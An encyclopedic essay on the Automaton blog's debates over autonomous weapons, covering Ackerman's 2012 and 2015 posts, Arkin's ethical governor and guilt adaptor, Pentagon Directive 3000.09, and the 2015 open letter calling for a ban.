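# Robot ethics in IEEE Spectrum's Automaton blog

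## The Automaton blog and its 2012 answer to Human Rights Watch

Automaton is the robotics blog of *IEEE Spectrum*, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). Most of its posts are news about machines such as legged robots, drones, androids and vacuum cleaners. Its writers have also argued about ethics, chiefly whether armies should build robots that pick their own targets, but also how people should treat robots with faces and what responsibilities roboticists have to the public. Evan Ackerman, the blog's best-known writer, published *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots* in late November 2012. In it, he opposed a call by the campaign group Human Rights Watch for a treaty banning autonomous armed robots.

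IEEE, which calls itself the world's largest technical professional organization, has published *IEEE Spectrum* since January 1964. Automaton is therefore close to the profession that builds robots, and Ackerman described the blog as "unashamedly pro-robot".

Erico Guizzo began covering robotics for *Spectrum* in 2007, and Ackerman started a separate site, BotJunkie, at about the same time (Guizzo and Ackerman, *Our Most-Read Robot Stories of the Last Decade*, 2020). When the two joined forces in 2011, Guizzo described Automaton as the home of in-depth technical posts and exclusives, and BotJunkie as a stream of thousands of short, funny stories that spread widely online. He promised BotJunkie's readers that Ackerman would keep the same style and tone, which helps explain why a post on the law of war has words in capitals and a joke about Isaac Asimov's Three Laws. Ackerman stayed, and in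 December 2024 a notice for a talk at Oregon State University, OSU Robotics' *Robots For People Who Know Nothing About Robots* (2024), gave his title as senior editor. The hundred most-viewed stories that Guizzo and Ackerman listed for the 2010s are mostly about hardware, but they include two of Ackerman's later posts on autonomous weapons, from 2015 and 2017.

The blog also publishes guest posts, such as a 2011 one by the roboticist David Hanson arguing for humanlike robots. These carry a notice that the views are the author's, not those of *Spectrum* or IEEE. The 2012 post on military robots runs under Ackerman's byline and is not a guest post.

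### The terms of the weapons debate

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack. A human "in the loop" must approve each use of force, while a human "on the loop" watches the weapon operate by itself and can step in. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* roughly matches these terms to the Pentagon's own. A "semi-autonomous" weapon engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected, and an "operator-supervised" one has a human on the loop. The same machine can fit either category. The defence company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to strike. "Meaningful human control", a phrase the 2015 open letter adopted, is a disputed standard for how much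 human control is enough.

International humanitarian law is the law of armed conflict, including the Geneva Conventions. One of its central duties is distinction, which requires fighters to tell combatants from civilians and attack only combatants. Rules of engagement, by contrast, are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force.

Human Rights Watch published its report in November 2012. It warned against developing autonomous armed robots and proposed that states ban them by treaty before armies came to rely on them. Ackerman replied about a week later.

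### Programs without motives

Ackerman first criticized the phrase "killer robots", which he thought was intentionally deceptive. It suggests a sinister motive, and robots have no motives, only programs that people write. A video that accompanied the report warned that such machines would "make the decisions about when, where, and who to attack". Ackerman replied that a robot, once released, only carries out its instructions. If somebody instructed it to attack random people at random times, there would be good reason to worry about that person rather than the robot.

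Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield who appeared in the video, shares the premise. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) imagined a care-home owner who saves money by letting elderly residents go cold, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. The thermostat is a device people use to secure compliance, and nobody would call it ethical. Sharkey considers a robot a more complicated device of the same sort.

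Ackerman thinks a robot's lack of motives makes it easy to determine who is responsible, while Sharkey thinks it makes this harder. The commander who sent the robot, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who chose to deploy it can each blame someone else, and any of them can suggest that the device was damaged. Responsibility is easier to assign in Ackerman's example of random attacks because the programmer intends the harm. If everyone involved acted in good faith and the robot kills the wrong person, "It's the human" is still true, but it does not identify which human is responsible.

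The premise also fits poorly with the rest of the post. After denying that robots have motives, Ackerman predicted that they could act as ethically as human soldiers, or more so, because they do not get tired, stressed or emotional. Sharkey had already objected to similar praise from Gordon Johnson, a former Pentagon official, remarking that all of it was equally true of a landmine and of his washing machine. Ackerman is probably most fairly read as predicting that armies with such robots would kill fewer people wrongly. That empirical claim depends on the robots being able to recognise whom they may attack, but not on their having a conscience.

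### Rifles, ice creams and distinction

In the video, Sharkey said that nothing in artificial intelligence or robotics could tell a combatant from a civilian, or a little girl pointing an ice cream from someone pointing a rifle. Ackerman expected robots to surpass humans at this "quite easily", and very soon, because they can gather more information. A robot can combine high-resolution cameras, infrared and ultraviolet imaging, radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and data from other robots. It can estimate a person's height and weight and check whether the object in their hand is metal. Darkness, smoke, noise and the destruction of a nearby robot also affect it less than they would affect a human.

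Ackerman was right about the ice cream, since ordinary image-recognition software now routinely tells such objects apart. Weapons have advanced too. Just Security describes a Russian munition, the V2U, that can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack targets without an operator.

Sharkey's article gives three reasons why robots could not meet the duty of distinction. First, sensors in 2012 could detect that something was human but not much more. Second, a computer needs a definition of a civilian that it can run, and the law does not supply one. The 1949 Geneva Convention relies on common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant. Third, soldiers use common sense and awareness of the battlefield to work out what a person is doing. Sharkey suspected that matching this ability might be computationally intractable, though he allowed that some unforeseen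 advance could change his mind.

More sensors do little to solve these last two problems. A farmer may carry a rifle to guard a herd, and a wounded soldier who is out of the fight and protected by law may be lying beside one. In both cases the robot can identify the rifle correctly and still misjudge the person. Sharkey's own example was the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles until it detects a radar signal, checks the signal against a database, and dives on the radar if it is not friendly. The Harpy cannot distinguish a radar on an anti-aircraft station from one on the roof of a school.

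Mistakes of this kind can happen without an autonomous weapon. Early in the 2026 war in Iran, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled a military facility in reportedly outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. A sharper camera alone would not have corrected the label.

Even if engineers can turn "combatant" into something a classifier can score, an accurate classifier can still mark many civilians as targets when combatants are rare. In an invented example, 100 of 10,000 people are combatants, and the classifier is right 99% of the time about both groups. It flags 99 of the combatants and 1% of the 9,900 civilians, which is another 99 people, so half of those it marks as targets are civilians.

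If *p* is the combatants' share of the population and *a* is the classifier's accuracy, the share of flagged people who are combatants is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)). When combatants are 1% of the population, civilians make up about 9% of those flagged even at 99.9% accuracy. When combatants are half the population, the civilian share is only 1% at 99% accuracy. The same machine might therefore do tolerably well against an army in open country and terribly in a town where a few insurgents live among thousands of residents. Sharkey was particularly worried about insurgent warfare.

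This doesn't refute Ackerman's claim, which compared robots with soldiers, because the same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 99% of the time. But it does mean that a robot could far outperform human eyesight and still select an appalling number of civilians.

### Holding fire and correcting mistakes

Ackerman proposed programming the robot not to act when it is uncertain. This is a better argument than the one about sensors, because a soldier who hesitates may die, whereas an army can order a robot not to use force even to protect itself. The law also favors restraint, since the 1977 protocol treats a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian.

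How much this instruction helps depends on whether the robot's confidence is low when it misidentifies someone. Suppose, in the illustration, that the designers let it fire only when its confidence is high, and that this spares 90 of the 99 civilians and 30 of the 99 combatants. It then attacks 69 combatants and nine civilians. That is a large improvement, but roughly one target in nine is still a civilian. The robot misidentifies those nine with high confidence, so an instruction to hold fire when in doubt does not protect them. Such errors may be more common in places unlike those where engineers tested the system. Someone must also set the confidence threshold. A stricter one lets more combatants go, which gives a commander under attack a strong reason to loosen it. The instruction to hold fire is "that simple", as Ackerman put it, but it is harder to set the threshold and show that it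 works in the field.

He also argued that humans keep making terrible mistakes, whereas an engineer can correct a robot so that it never repeats a mistake, and then correct every other robot. This is a real advantage of software, but the post leaves out that every robot has the fault until someone finds it. A flaw in shared code can produce the same wrongful attack in many places on one day, which one soldier's bad judgment cannot do. Engineers also can't always remove a single error from a system that learned from data. They may have to retrain it, and then look for errors that the retraining introduced.

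Ackerman's case against the treaty itself was weaker. He wrote that robots were already a major part of the military, that their importance would grow, and that nobody can outlaw progress out of fear. But Human Rights Watch wanted to ban autonomous armed robots, and according to Sharkey, every armed robot then in use had a person in the loop. A ban could have left those robots and bomb-disposal robots unaffected.

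Ackerman conceded that there would be accidents, and attributed the disagreement to his own optimism and the campaigners' pessimism. He thought the question was whether autonomous weapons would on balance help or harm people in conflict. Sharkey thought this was not enough to decide the matter, because he held that using a weapon without a clear chain of accountability is not a moral option. Ackerman was optimistic because he believed that people can program robots to act ethically. The roboticist Ronald Arkin was trying to do this with his "ethical governor" software.

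### What the Pentagon directive requires

Ackerman offered one piece of evidence that a ban was unnecessary. He reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter had just signed directives under which military robots would "never, ever, ever be operated without a human in the loop". But the account he quoted from the defence blog Danger Room does not support this claim. It describes officials certifying that a weapon's design lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of force. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense (2012) issued on November 21, contains the same phrase.

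Having a human in the loop, who approves each attack, is very different from requiring human judgment, which can come earlier. An officer who switches on a defensive system for an hour, in a known area and against a known kind of threat, has exercised judgment without approving any individual shot. The 2012 directive defined an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, selects and engages targets "without further intervention by a human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The Pentagon would hardly have needed to set terms for such weapons if it had ruled them out.

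Others shared Ackerman's misreading. According to Lawfare, some leaders inside the department mistook the directive's review process for a de facto barrier to autonomous systems. As late as June 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". More careful government statements describe a looser requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 US white paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term and says no fixed level of judgment suits every case.

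The Pentagon replaced the 2012 text in January 2023 but kept the phrase. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. A weapon must keep to the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. If it cannot, it must break off the engagement or get further input from the operator, a requirement similar to Ackerman's rule about holding fire. The text also slows Ackerman's fleet-wide correction, because the services must test changes made after a weapon's first operational trials, and a substantially different algorithm can require a new review of an approved weapon.

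The main hurdle is that review, in which three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and three must approve it again before forces field it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt, including semi-autonomous weapons and supervised systems that strike objects, not people, to defend bases or crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that senior officials can also waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The clinic also complained that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level of judgment is, and Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the 2012 version's ambiguities.

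The wording is being revised again. On June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. On June 10, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would add human supervision, a means of stopping the weapon, records of how it selected its targets, and a central file of failures and near misses. It would not require a person to approve each attack, though Ackerman told his readers that the Pentagon had already promised such approval.

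## Arkin's ethical governor for armed robots

The ethical governor is a software component that checks each lethal action an armed robot is about to take and blocks any that break coded rules. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, drew the rules from international humanitarian law and rules of engagement. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. Arkin had already built a prototype and run it in simulation when Ackerman asserted in 2012 that people can program robots to act ethically.

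The US Army Research Office paid for the work, which began in July 2006. Arkin (2009), in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, told the army that the three-year project had met all its goals. One was a survey of opinion about lethal robots, and the other was an artificial "conscience", meant to produce robots that could "perhaps act more humanely than humans do under highly stressful conditions". The project was small, with the grant covering half the time of three graduate students, less of one undergraduate's, and a tenth of Arkin's. Arkin called the first steps "very preliminary and subject to major revision" in an early report on the design, which the security writer Schneier (2008) excerpted in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*.

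Arkin designed the governor for autonomous weapons. He argues that a human is still in the loop "at the highest level" even with these weapons, because someone must give the robot its mission. This is a much looser sense of "in the loop" than usual.

### Between the choice of action and the weapon

In an ordinary robot, a behavioral controller turns sensor data into a proposed action and passes it to the actuators, the parts that move the machine or release a weapon. The governor sits between the controller and the actuators. In *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016) describe it as largely a "bolt-on" component, so the controller need not contain any law. In their demonstrations, the controller tries to attack every enemy target it identifies, and all the restraint comes from the governor.

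They write ρ for a response the robot might make and P for the set of all its possible responses. In situation Sᵢ, the symbol ρ-lethalᵢⱼ stands for lethal response number j, such as firing a particular weapon. Pₗ-ethical and Pₗ-unethical are the sets of ethical and unethical lethal responses. The robot must satisfy

ρ ∉ Pₗ-unethical, for every response ρ that it carries out,

where ∉ means "is not a member of". If a proposed ρ-lethalᵢⱼ belongs to Pₗ-ethical, the governor lets it through. If not, the governor maps it to ∅, the null response, in which the robot does not attack, or to an acceptable alternative. It then notifies the robot's planning software, which can revise the tactics or the whole mission, and sends the operator the constraint cₖ, from the constraint set C, that the attack would have violated.

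This notation defines the goal, and the constraints determine which of the two sets each response belongs to. Each constraint is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), its legal or military origin, a flag that turns it on or off, plain-language descriptions, and a logical condition. For instance, the prohibition on attacking cultural property has the condition "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark". Prohibitions come from the law of war and the rules of engagement, while obligations come only from the rules of engagement.

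To test these conditions, one part of the governor converts sensor readings, mission data and outside intelligence into statements such as "the target is within a kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". It posts them on a shared "blackboard" and recomputes them each time the controller proposes an action. Another part applies the constraints. In letters that are not Arkin's, the robot may fire only if

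D and not (f₁ or f₂ or …) and (o₁ or o₂ or …) and K.

D means that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty. Each f is the condition of an active prohibition, each o is the condition of an active obligation, and K means that a proportionate way of attacking exists. If any prohibition's condition is true, the robot cannot attack. If none is true, at least one obligation's condition must still be true. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) insist on this second test in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* because they think permission to kill is not enough and the mission's orders must require the attack. The check runs only while commanders have authorized lethal force, military necessity exists and someone has accepted responsibility.

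Under the algorithm, if a target has surrendered or been wounded, the robot treats the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take a prisoner.

### Calculating collateral damage

K depends on proportionality, the requirement that an attack not cause damage out of proportion to its military purpose. Arkin also adopted the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires attackers to try to reduce civilian deaths, not just to avoid intending them.

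The prototype begins with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It goes through the positions from which the robot could release that weapon, discards any that would violate a prohibition, and estimates the "carnage" from each of the rest, counting casualties and damage to buildings. It keeps the position with the lowest estimate. If even that is too high for the target's importance, it tries a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, the governor blocks the attack. A table sets the limit:

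| Military necessity of the target | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

Arkin's group made these values up for the demonstration. An army that used the design would have to supply its own, and it would make most of the moral judgments about proportionality when it filled in that table and ranked the targets, before the robot took off.

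### Two simulated flights

Arkin and two of his students, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, tested the governor in MissionLab, Georgia Tech's software for specifying and simulating robot missions. A simulated drone flew a set route with orders to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside designated kill zones.

On one flight, the drone finds enemy soldiers at a funeral. The scenario follows an event of 2006, when the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a cemetery. The steps are these:

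1. The drone identifies the soldiers, and its controller proposes to attack them.
2. The governor posts four statements: the target is identified, it is a group of soldiers, it is inside a kill zone, and it is near a cultural landmark.
3. The governor retrieves the active constraints and checks the prohibitions first. The cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, so the condition of the cultural-property rule is true.
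4. The governor suppresses the attack, and the drone resumes its mission.
5. The planning software receives the constraint that caused the refusal, so that it can inform the human commander.

On another flight the drone finds a convoy with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the orders require an attack on enemy convoys. The governor rejects a release point from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, and keeps searching until it finds one that spares both the hospital and the apartments. The people in the taxi may still die, but the governor permits the strike because the convoy is important enough to allow limited collateral damage.

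This result shows that the code does less than Walzer's principle seems to require. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb has a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy and can harm civilians up to 2,000 feet away. A Hellfire missile has a 20% chance and can harm them up to 20 feet away. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the procedure accepts the first weapon whose damage falls within the limit, so it never weighs a civilian's life against the lower chance of success. It minimizes harm only by choosing among release points for that weapon.

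The simulations showed that the rules can run as software, that a prohibition overrides an order to attack, and that the operator can learn why. They could not show that a real robot would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, because they included no comparison with soldiers and the simulated robot did not have to work out for itself what it was seeing.

### What the robot must already know

In both flights the drone had already identified the enemy correctly. Arkin and colleagues openly assume that a robot can tell targets apart accurately and measure its own uncertainty, an ability they describe as "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations". Sharkey's objection about distinction applies to the robot's identification of targets, which the governor takes as input. In the earlier illustration, the robot misidentified nine civilians with high confidence. The governor would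 treat them as combatants and approve the attack if they were inside a kill zone and nowhere near a protected building.

The governor also depends on information about its surroundings. If nobody has marked a cemetery on the map and the sensors miss it, no statement about a landmark reaches the blackboard, the prohibition isn't triggered, and the attack can go ahead. The certainty test helps when the robot is unsure about a target, but not when it doesn't know a building is there. The mislabeled girls' school in Iran is a human example of the same failure.

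P. W. Singer, who writes about robots in war, made a related objection. He imagined a machine with a checklist that asks whether the target is a Soviet-made T-80 tank, whether it is in an authorized free-fire zone, and whether there are friendly troops or civilians within 200 meters. Schneier's *History and Ethics of Military Robots* quotes his warning that such a machine "may not prove so simple in the reality of war", even if its software followed every rule and had no bugs. A T-80 is comparatively easy to identify by its shape, but a civilian and an insurgent may look the same.

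Georgia Tech's *Military Robots for the 'War After Next'* (2009) reports that Arkin admitted robots could not yet distinguish combatants from noncombatants, but saw no fundamental limitation that would prevent it. Much as Ackerman later did, he expected robots to surpass human performance with faster processors, a wider range of sensors and data from many vantage points. A robot that is unsure can also maneuver for a better look. In *Communications of the ACM*, Arkin wrote that he did not believe an unmanned system would ever be perfectly ethical in battle, but that it could ultimately do better than human soldiers.

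Better sensors do not answer the harder part of Sharkey's objection. The governor cannot itself determine what a person is doing, so it can be only as good as the system that supplies that information.

### Guilt as a number

Arkin's group added an ethical adaptor because the governor's forecasts can be wrong. The adaptor disables a robot's weapons as a variable called "guilt" rises. Arkin and colleagues note that the robot does not feel anything. Just under half of respondents in the project's survey thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot.

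After each attack, the robot compares the damage it observes, d, with the damage the governor forecast, d̂. If d − d̂ exceeds a set tolerance, the adaptor raises the guilt value by

Guiltᵢⱼ = aⱼ(βⱼ − θᵢ), where βⱼ = Σₖ σₖβⱼₖ + τ.

Here i is the robot and j is the situation. βⱼ measures how serious the outcome is, and θᵢ is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The four βⱼₖ are friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allows, and civilian structural damage beyond what that importance allows. Each σₖ is the weight given to one of these, and τ comes from operator input. The factor aⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and decreases as the mission becomes more important.

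In the demonstration, a robotic helicopter bombs a target after forecasting no civilian harm. Two noncombatants die and a building is badly damaged. The weights are 1 for each noncombatant death, 50 for the excess in casualties and 25 for the excess in structural damage. With a factor of 0.75 and nothing entered for θᵢ or τ, the guilt value is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75. That is above the threshold for bombs, so the adaptor switches them off. The helicopter attacks its next target with Hellfire missiles and again kills more civilians than it forecast. Guilt reaches the maximum of 100, and every weapon shuts down until an operator overrides the adaptor or a review takes place after the mission. The helicopter can still do reconnaissance.

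Arkin's group chose the weights arbitrarily, but the example also shows that "guilt" in this design is mostly a measure of unexpected damage. The two deaths themselves contribute 1.5 points, and almost all the rest comes from damage beyond the permitted level. When the robot has forecast the deaths correctly, the comparison adds no guilt, so the deaths of the people in the taxi would not raise the score unless an operator criticized the strike. On a high-priority mission, where the factor is 0.5, the same bombing would score only 38.5. Using guilt to disable weapons is still sensible, although it takes effect only after people have died. A robot whose forecasts keep failing should not keep its largest bombs, and the value cannot fall during a mission unless an operator intervenes.

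### Who answers for the attack

Before a mission, the operator uses the design's responsibility advisor to enter their name, military ID number and the date of their last training, then picks a mission that a commander has approved. The operator must accept each obligation to use force one at a time, review any prohibitions that have changed since the training, and type their name to take final responsibility.

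The advisor also handles overrides. Two authorized people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must each send a code to make the robot fire when the governor forbids it. The operator sees which rules the attack would break and has to acknowledge each one. The system logs the override and reports it to military lawyers and international authorities. One person can stop the robot from firing, at once and without explanation. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wise to omit the override that permits firing, so that the system could err only by holding fire.

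In logical terms, an override reverses the governor's decision, turning "do not fire" into "fire" or the other way round. This is risky if taken literally. Suppose an operator overrides a permission to fire and the governor then switches to "do not fire". The override would turn that decision back into "fire". A fielded version would need a stop command that prevents firing whatever the governor decides.

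Arkin's group meant the advisor partly as a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who argued that nobody could justly be held responsible for a war crime by a fully autonomous robot. They answered that people can explicitly accept responsibility at every stage, from writing the constraints to launching the mission, though they called it naive to think this would solve every problem. Sharkey feared that the commander, programmer and manufacturer would blame one another, and a signed record would make that harder. But it would not settle whether it is fair to hold the signer responsible, because an operator can understand every rule on the screen and still be unable to foresee that the robot will mistake a farmer for a fighter.

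Andreas Matthias, another philosopher, had argued that operators cannot be held responsible for machines that learn, because they cannot predict what such machines will do. Arkin and colleagues replied that their ethical components use explicit rules that people can inspect, and that nothing the robot learns may change those rules during a mission. This is a good answer for the rules, but it does not cover the target-recognition system the governor would have to rely on, which would have learned from data.

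The group had only partly implemented the advisor by 2009. In the feasibility test, an experimenter posed as an inexperienced user and confirmed that the right obligations and prohibitions appeared for two missions. Further experiments were still needed to find out whether such warnings make operators obey the law more often.

### Later work and Automaton's coverage

The survey article *Machine Ethics* credits Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor for robots. In later work with physical machines, Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory put a robot in a situation where it had to choose whom to save, and the choice paralyzed it, according to Georgia Tech's *Ethical trap* (2014). Arkin's governor avoids this kind of deadlock because it always permits holding fire. That is a reasonable default for a weapon, but it leaves out cases in which doing nothing also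 leads to deaths, such as when a robot could stop an attack on civilians but has no order to do so.

Winfield later raised a more basic objection. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) argued that building an ethical robot necessarily makes an unethical one easier to build, and in three experiments they found it "remarkably easy" to modify an ethical robot to behave unethically. Arkin's design looks vulnerable to the same problem, since each prohibition is a database entry with a flag that turns it off. Two-person codes protect against a rash operator but not against an army that decides to delete the rules.

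Automaton does not appear to have published a post about the governor. Ackerman's 2012 post mentions neither Arkin nor the software, although Arkin's work would have given his claim about ethical programming some technical support. Ackerman did cover another of Arkin's projects, a small robot that protects virtual food from a thief by visiting empty hiding places, as squirrels do. In that post, he left readers to "speculate on what might happen with deceptive military robots" and linked to the group's writing on the ethics without describing it. In *We should not ban ‘Killer Robots,’ and here’s why*, Ackerman (2015) wrote that "we really need" a way of making autonomous armed robots ethical, which had been Arkin's aim since 2006.

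Arkin himself argued for continued research and against an immediate ban in a 2015 guest post on the blog, *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties*. He did not name the governor or explain how it works. He acknowledged "profound technological challenges", including recognizing people who are out of the fight because they are wounded or have surrendered. The governor's algorithm has a branch for such people, but another system must recognize them first.

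## The 2015 dispute over banning autonomous weapons

On July 28, 2015, at the opening of an artificial intelligence conference in Buenos Aires, researchers announced an open letter calling for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Ackerman argued against it on Automaton within two days. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had helped organize the letter, replied on the same blog. Arkin's guest post followed on August 5.

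The letter had strong support among roboticists. Tegmark (2015), in *Open letter on AI weapons*, counted over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 other people among the first signatories. Fourteen of them were current or past presidents of professional bodies, including IEEE's Robotics and Automation Society.

### From mistaken targets to an arms race

In the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), the signatories wrote that the key question was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They did not address whether a robot could tell a civilian from a combatant, which had been the subject of much of the argument in 2012. They thought armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, and that if any major power pushed ahead, a race was "virtually inevitable". Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no rare or costly materials,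 so every significant military power could mass-produce them. The weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and reach the black market, where terrorists, dictators and warlords could buy them. The signatories considered them ideal for assassinations and for killing members of one ethnic group.

The letter's main worry does not depend on robots making mistakes. A drone becomes a more dangerous assassin as it gets better at recognizing people, so the better sensors and software that Ackerman and Arkin were counting on would make the problem worse. Russell came to the same view of the earlier campaign, calling its focus on accidental targeting "a strategic mistake" in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

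The proposed ban was narrower than the phrase "killer robots" suggests. The signatories wanted to stop weapons such as an armed quadcopter that searches for and kills people who fit a set description. The ban left out cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, because people make all the targeting decisions for those.

### Whether the technology is too cheap to ban

Ackerman's first new argument, which Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* quotes at length, was that a ban could not work because nobody was going to stop research on commercial drones. Companies wanted quadcopters with longer endurance, more autonomy and bigger payloads, "because everybody wants delivery drones", and armies wanted the same things. Ackerman thought small commercial quadcopters might already be as advanced as small military ones, and much cheaper.

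A roboticist's blog supported him on this point. According to Robotistry's *A Few Thoughts on “Killer Robots”*, a high school student could turn a radio-controlled quadcopter into a crude autonomous weapon, and the treaty against land mines has not stopped people from burying homemade bombs in roads. The software is no easier to ban, because reversing one sign in the goal that steers a self-driving car away from pedestrians would steer it into them.

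The signatories agreed that the weapons would be cheap but saw this as the reason to act early. The two sides differ over what a ban is for. Ackerman is right that a ban will fail if it has to stop anyone from ever building an armed robot, but a few homemade drones would not defeat a ban meant to keep armies from ordering such weapons by the hundred thousand and arms companies from selling them. Walsh had this second aim in mind when he told Communications of the ACM that no arms company in the world sells blinding lasers because of the ban on them.

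Chemical weapons, which the letter also cites, are a better precedent than blinding lasers, since few armies badly wanted the lasers. States banned chemical weapons even though much of the equipment for making them also has peaceful uses.

Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied on the blog with *Why We Really Should Ban Autonomous Weapons*. Robotistry quotes the phrase "severe stigmatization" from the pro-ban side of the Automaton exchange and doubts that a ban would achieve anything more. But stigma might achieve much of what the signatories wanted, since it matters quite a lot to a listed company that needs export licenses and engineers, though little to a terrorist.

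### Safer than soldiers, mission for mission

Ackerman thought the real question was whether armed robots could do better than armed humans, with fewer casualties on both sides. In the extracts in Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*, he compared them to self-driving cars. He argued that nobody should expect such a car to be perfectly safe, but if it is 5 percent more likely to keep you safe than your own driving, you are better off letting it drive. He expected robots to match or beat humans at identifying enemy combatants because they could follow rules of engagement based on whether the target has a weapon, whether it is pointed at you, whether it has been fired and whether you have been hit.

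These questions are an odd choice because they are mostly about danger to whoever is deciding whether to shoot. The best argument for armed robots, which Ackerman had made in 2012, is that a robot can ignore that danger and hold fire.

The car comparison also has problems. A passenger chooses the car and benefits from its safety, while civilians near an armed robot have no such choice. People in traffic also don't try to fool the car. Robotistry predicts that people hunted by robots will get better at disguising themselves as noncombatants, so tests could overstate how well a robot would perform in use.

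The same post's more important objection is that Arkin compares a robot with a soldier on the same mission. Ackerman makes the same comparison, so the objection weakens his argument just as much. Engineers often make machines autonomous so they can do things that were not possible before, such as urgent work where the radio link is too slow for remote control. Armed robots would probably fly missions that soldiers never did, and people would die on those too.

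As a hypothetical example, suppose robots cause 5% fewer deaths per mission than soldiers, but armies fly 10% more missions because they have robots. Total deaths would still rise by 4.5%, since 0.95 × 1.10 = 1.045.

If deaths per mission fall by a share *r* and the number of missions rises by a share *g*, total deaths change by a factor of (1 − *r*)(1 + *g*). They rise whenever *g* is greater than *r*/(1 − *r*). About 5.3% more missions would cancel a 5% improvement, while the number of missions would have to double to cancel a 50% improvement. Ackerman's argument is therefore much stronger if robots are far better than soldiers than if they are only 5 percent better, the figure he used. Some of the new missions might replace something worse, such as shelling a whole street, and those would reduce total deaths.

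The signatories noted that machines spare the owner's soldiers but lower the threshold for going to battle. Ackerman conceded the risk but replied that this had been true "ever since someone realized that they could throw a rock" instead of walking up to an enemy and punching them. He thought half a century of ballistic and cruise missiles had already made that threshold pretty low.

This is hard to reconcile with Ackerman's first argument, that armed robots are cheap and easy to build. Cruise missiles are expensive, and many armed groups cannot get them. If he is right about the robots, they make attacks easier for many people who have never owned a missile.

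### Arkin and the duty to build

Ackerman argued that if autonomous weapons might reduce deaths, "aren't we then ethically obligated to develop them?" Arkin made the argument more carefully in the guest post on IEEE Spectrum, writing that there "may even exist a moral imperative" to use a robot if it can eventually follow international humanitarian law better than humans do. He compared this to Human Rights Watch's own position that armies fighting in cities have a moral duty to use precision-guided munitions.

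Arkin began by describing how badly people behave in war. Soldiers take revenge after heavy losses, use degrading names for the enemy, misread unclear orders, come under pressure to produce a high body count, and sometimes enjoy killing. Arkin then gave four reasons to expect robots to do better. Three match Ackerman's from 2012: robots can hold fire when unsure of a target, have no emotions to cloud their judgment, and can combine more information than people can. The fourth is that robots in a team with human soldiers could watch how everyone behaves and report violations, which might also discourage them.

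Most of these benefits do not require an autonomous weapon. An unarmed robot with a camera can report war crimes. Software can combine sensor data and show the result to a person, who then decides. A remotely operated robot has no life to protect either, so its operator can wait. Only the lack of emotions clearly favors removing the human from the decision, because a remote operator, though not under fire, can still be angry or exhausted.

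Vice similarly suggested that AI that tells civilians from combatants could help human soldiers do so. The signatories also wrote that AI could make battlefields safer "without creating new tools for killing people". If so, the duty to save civilians requires building these aids. It requires building autonomous weapons only where a person with the same software would do worse or could not take part, as when an enemy jams the radio link.

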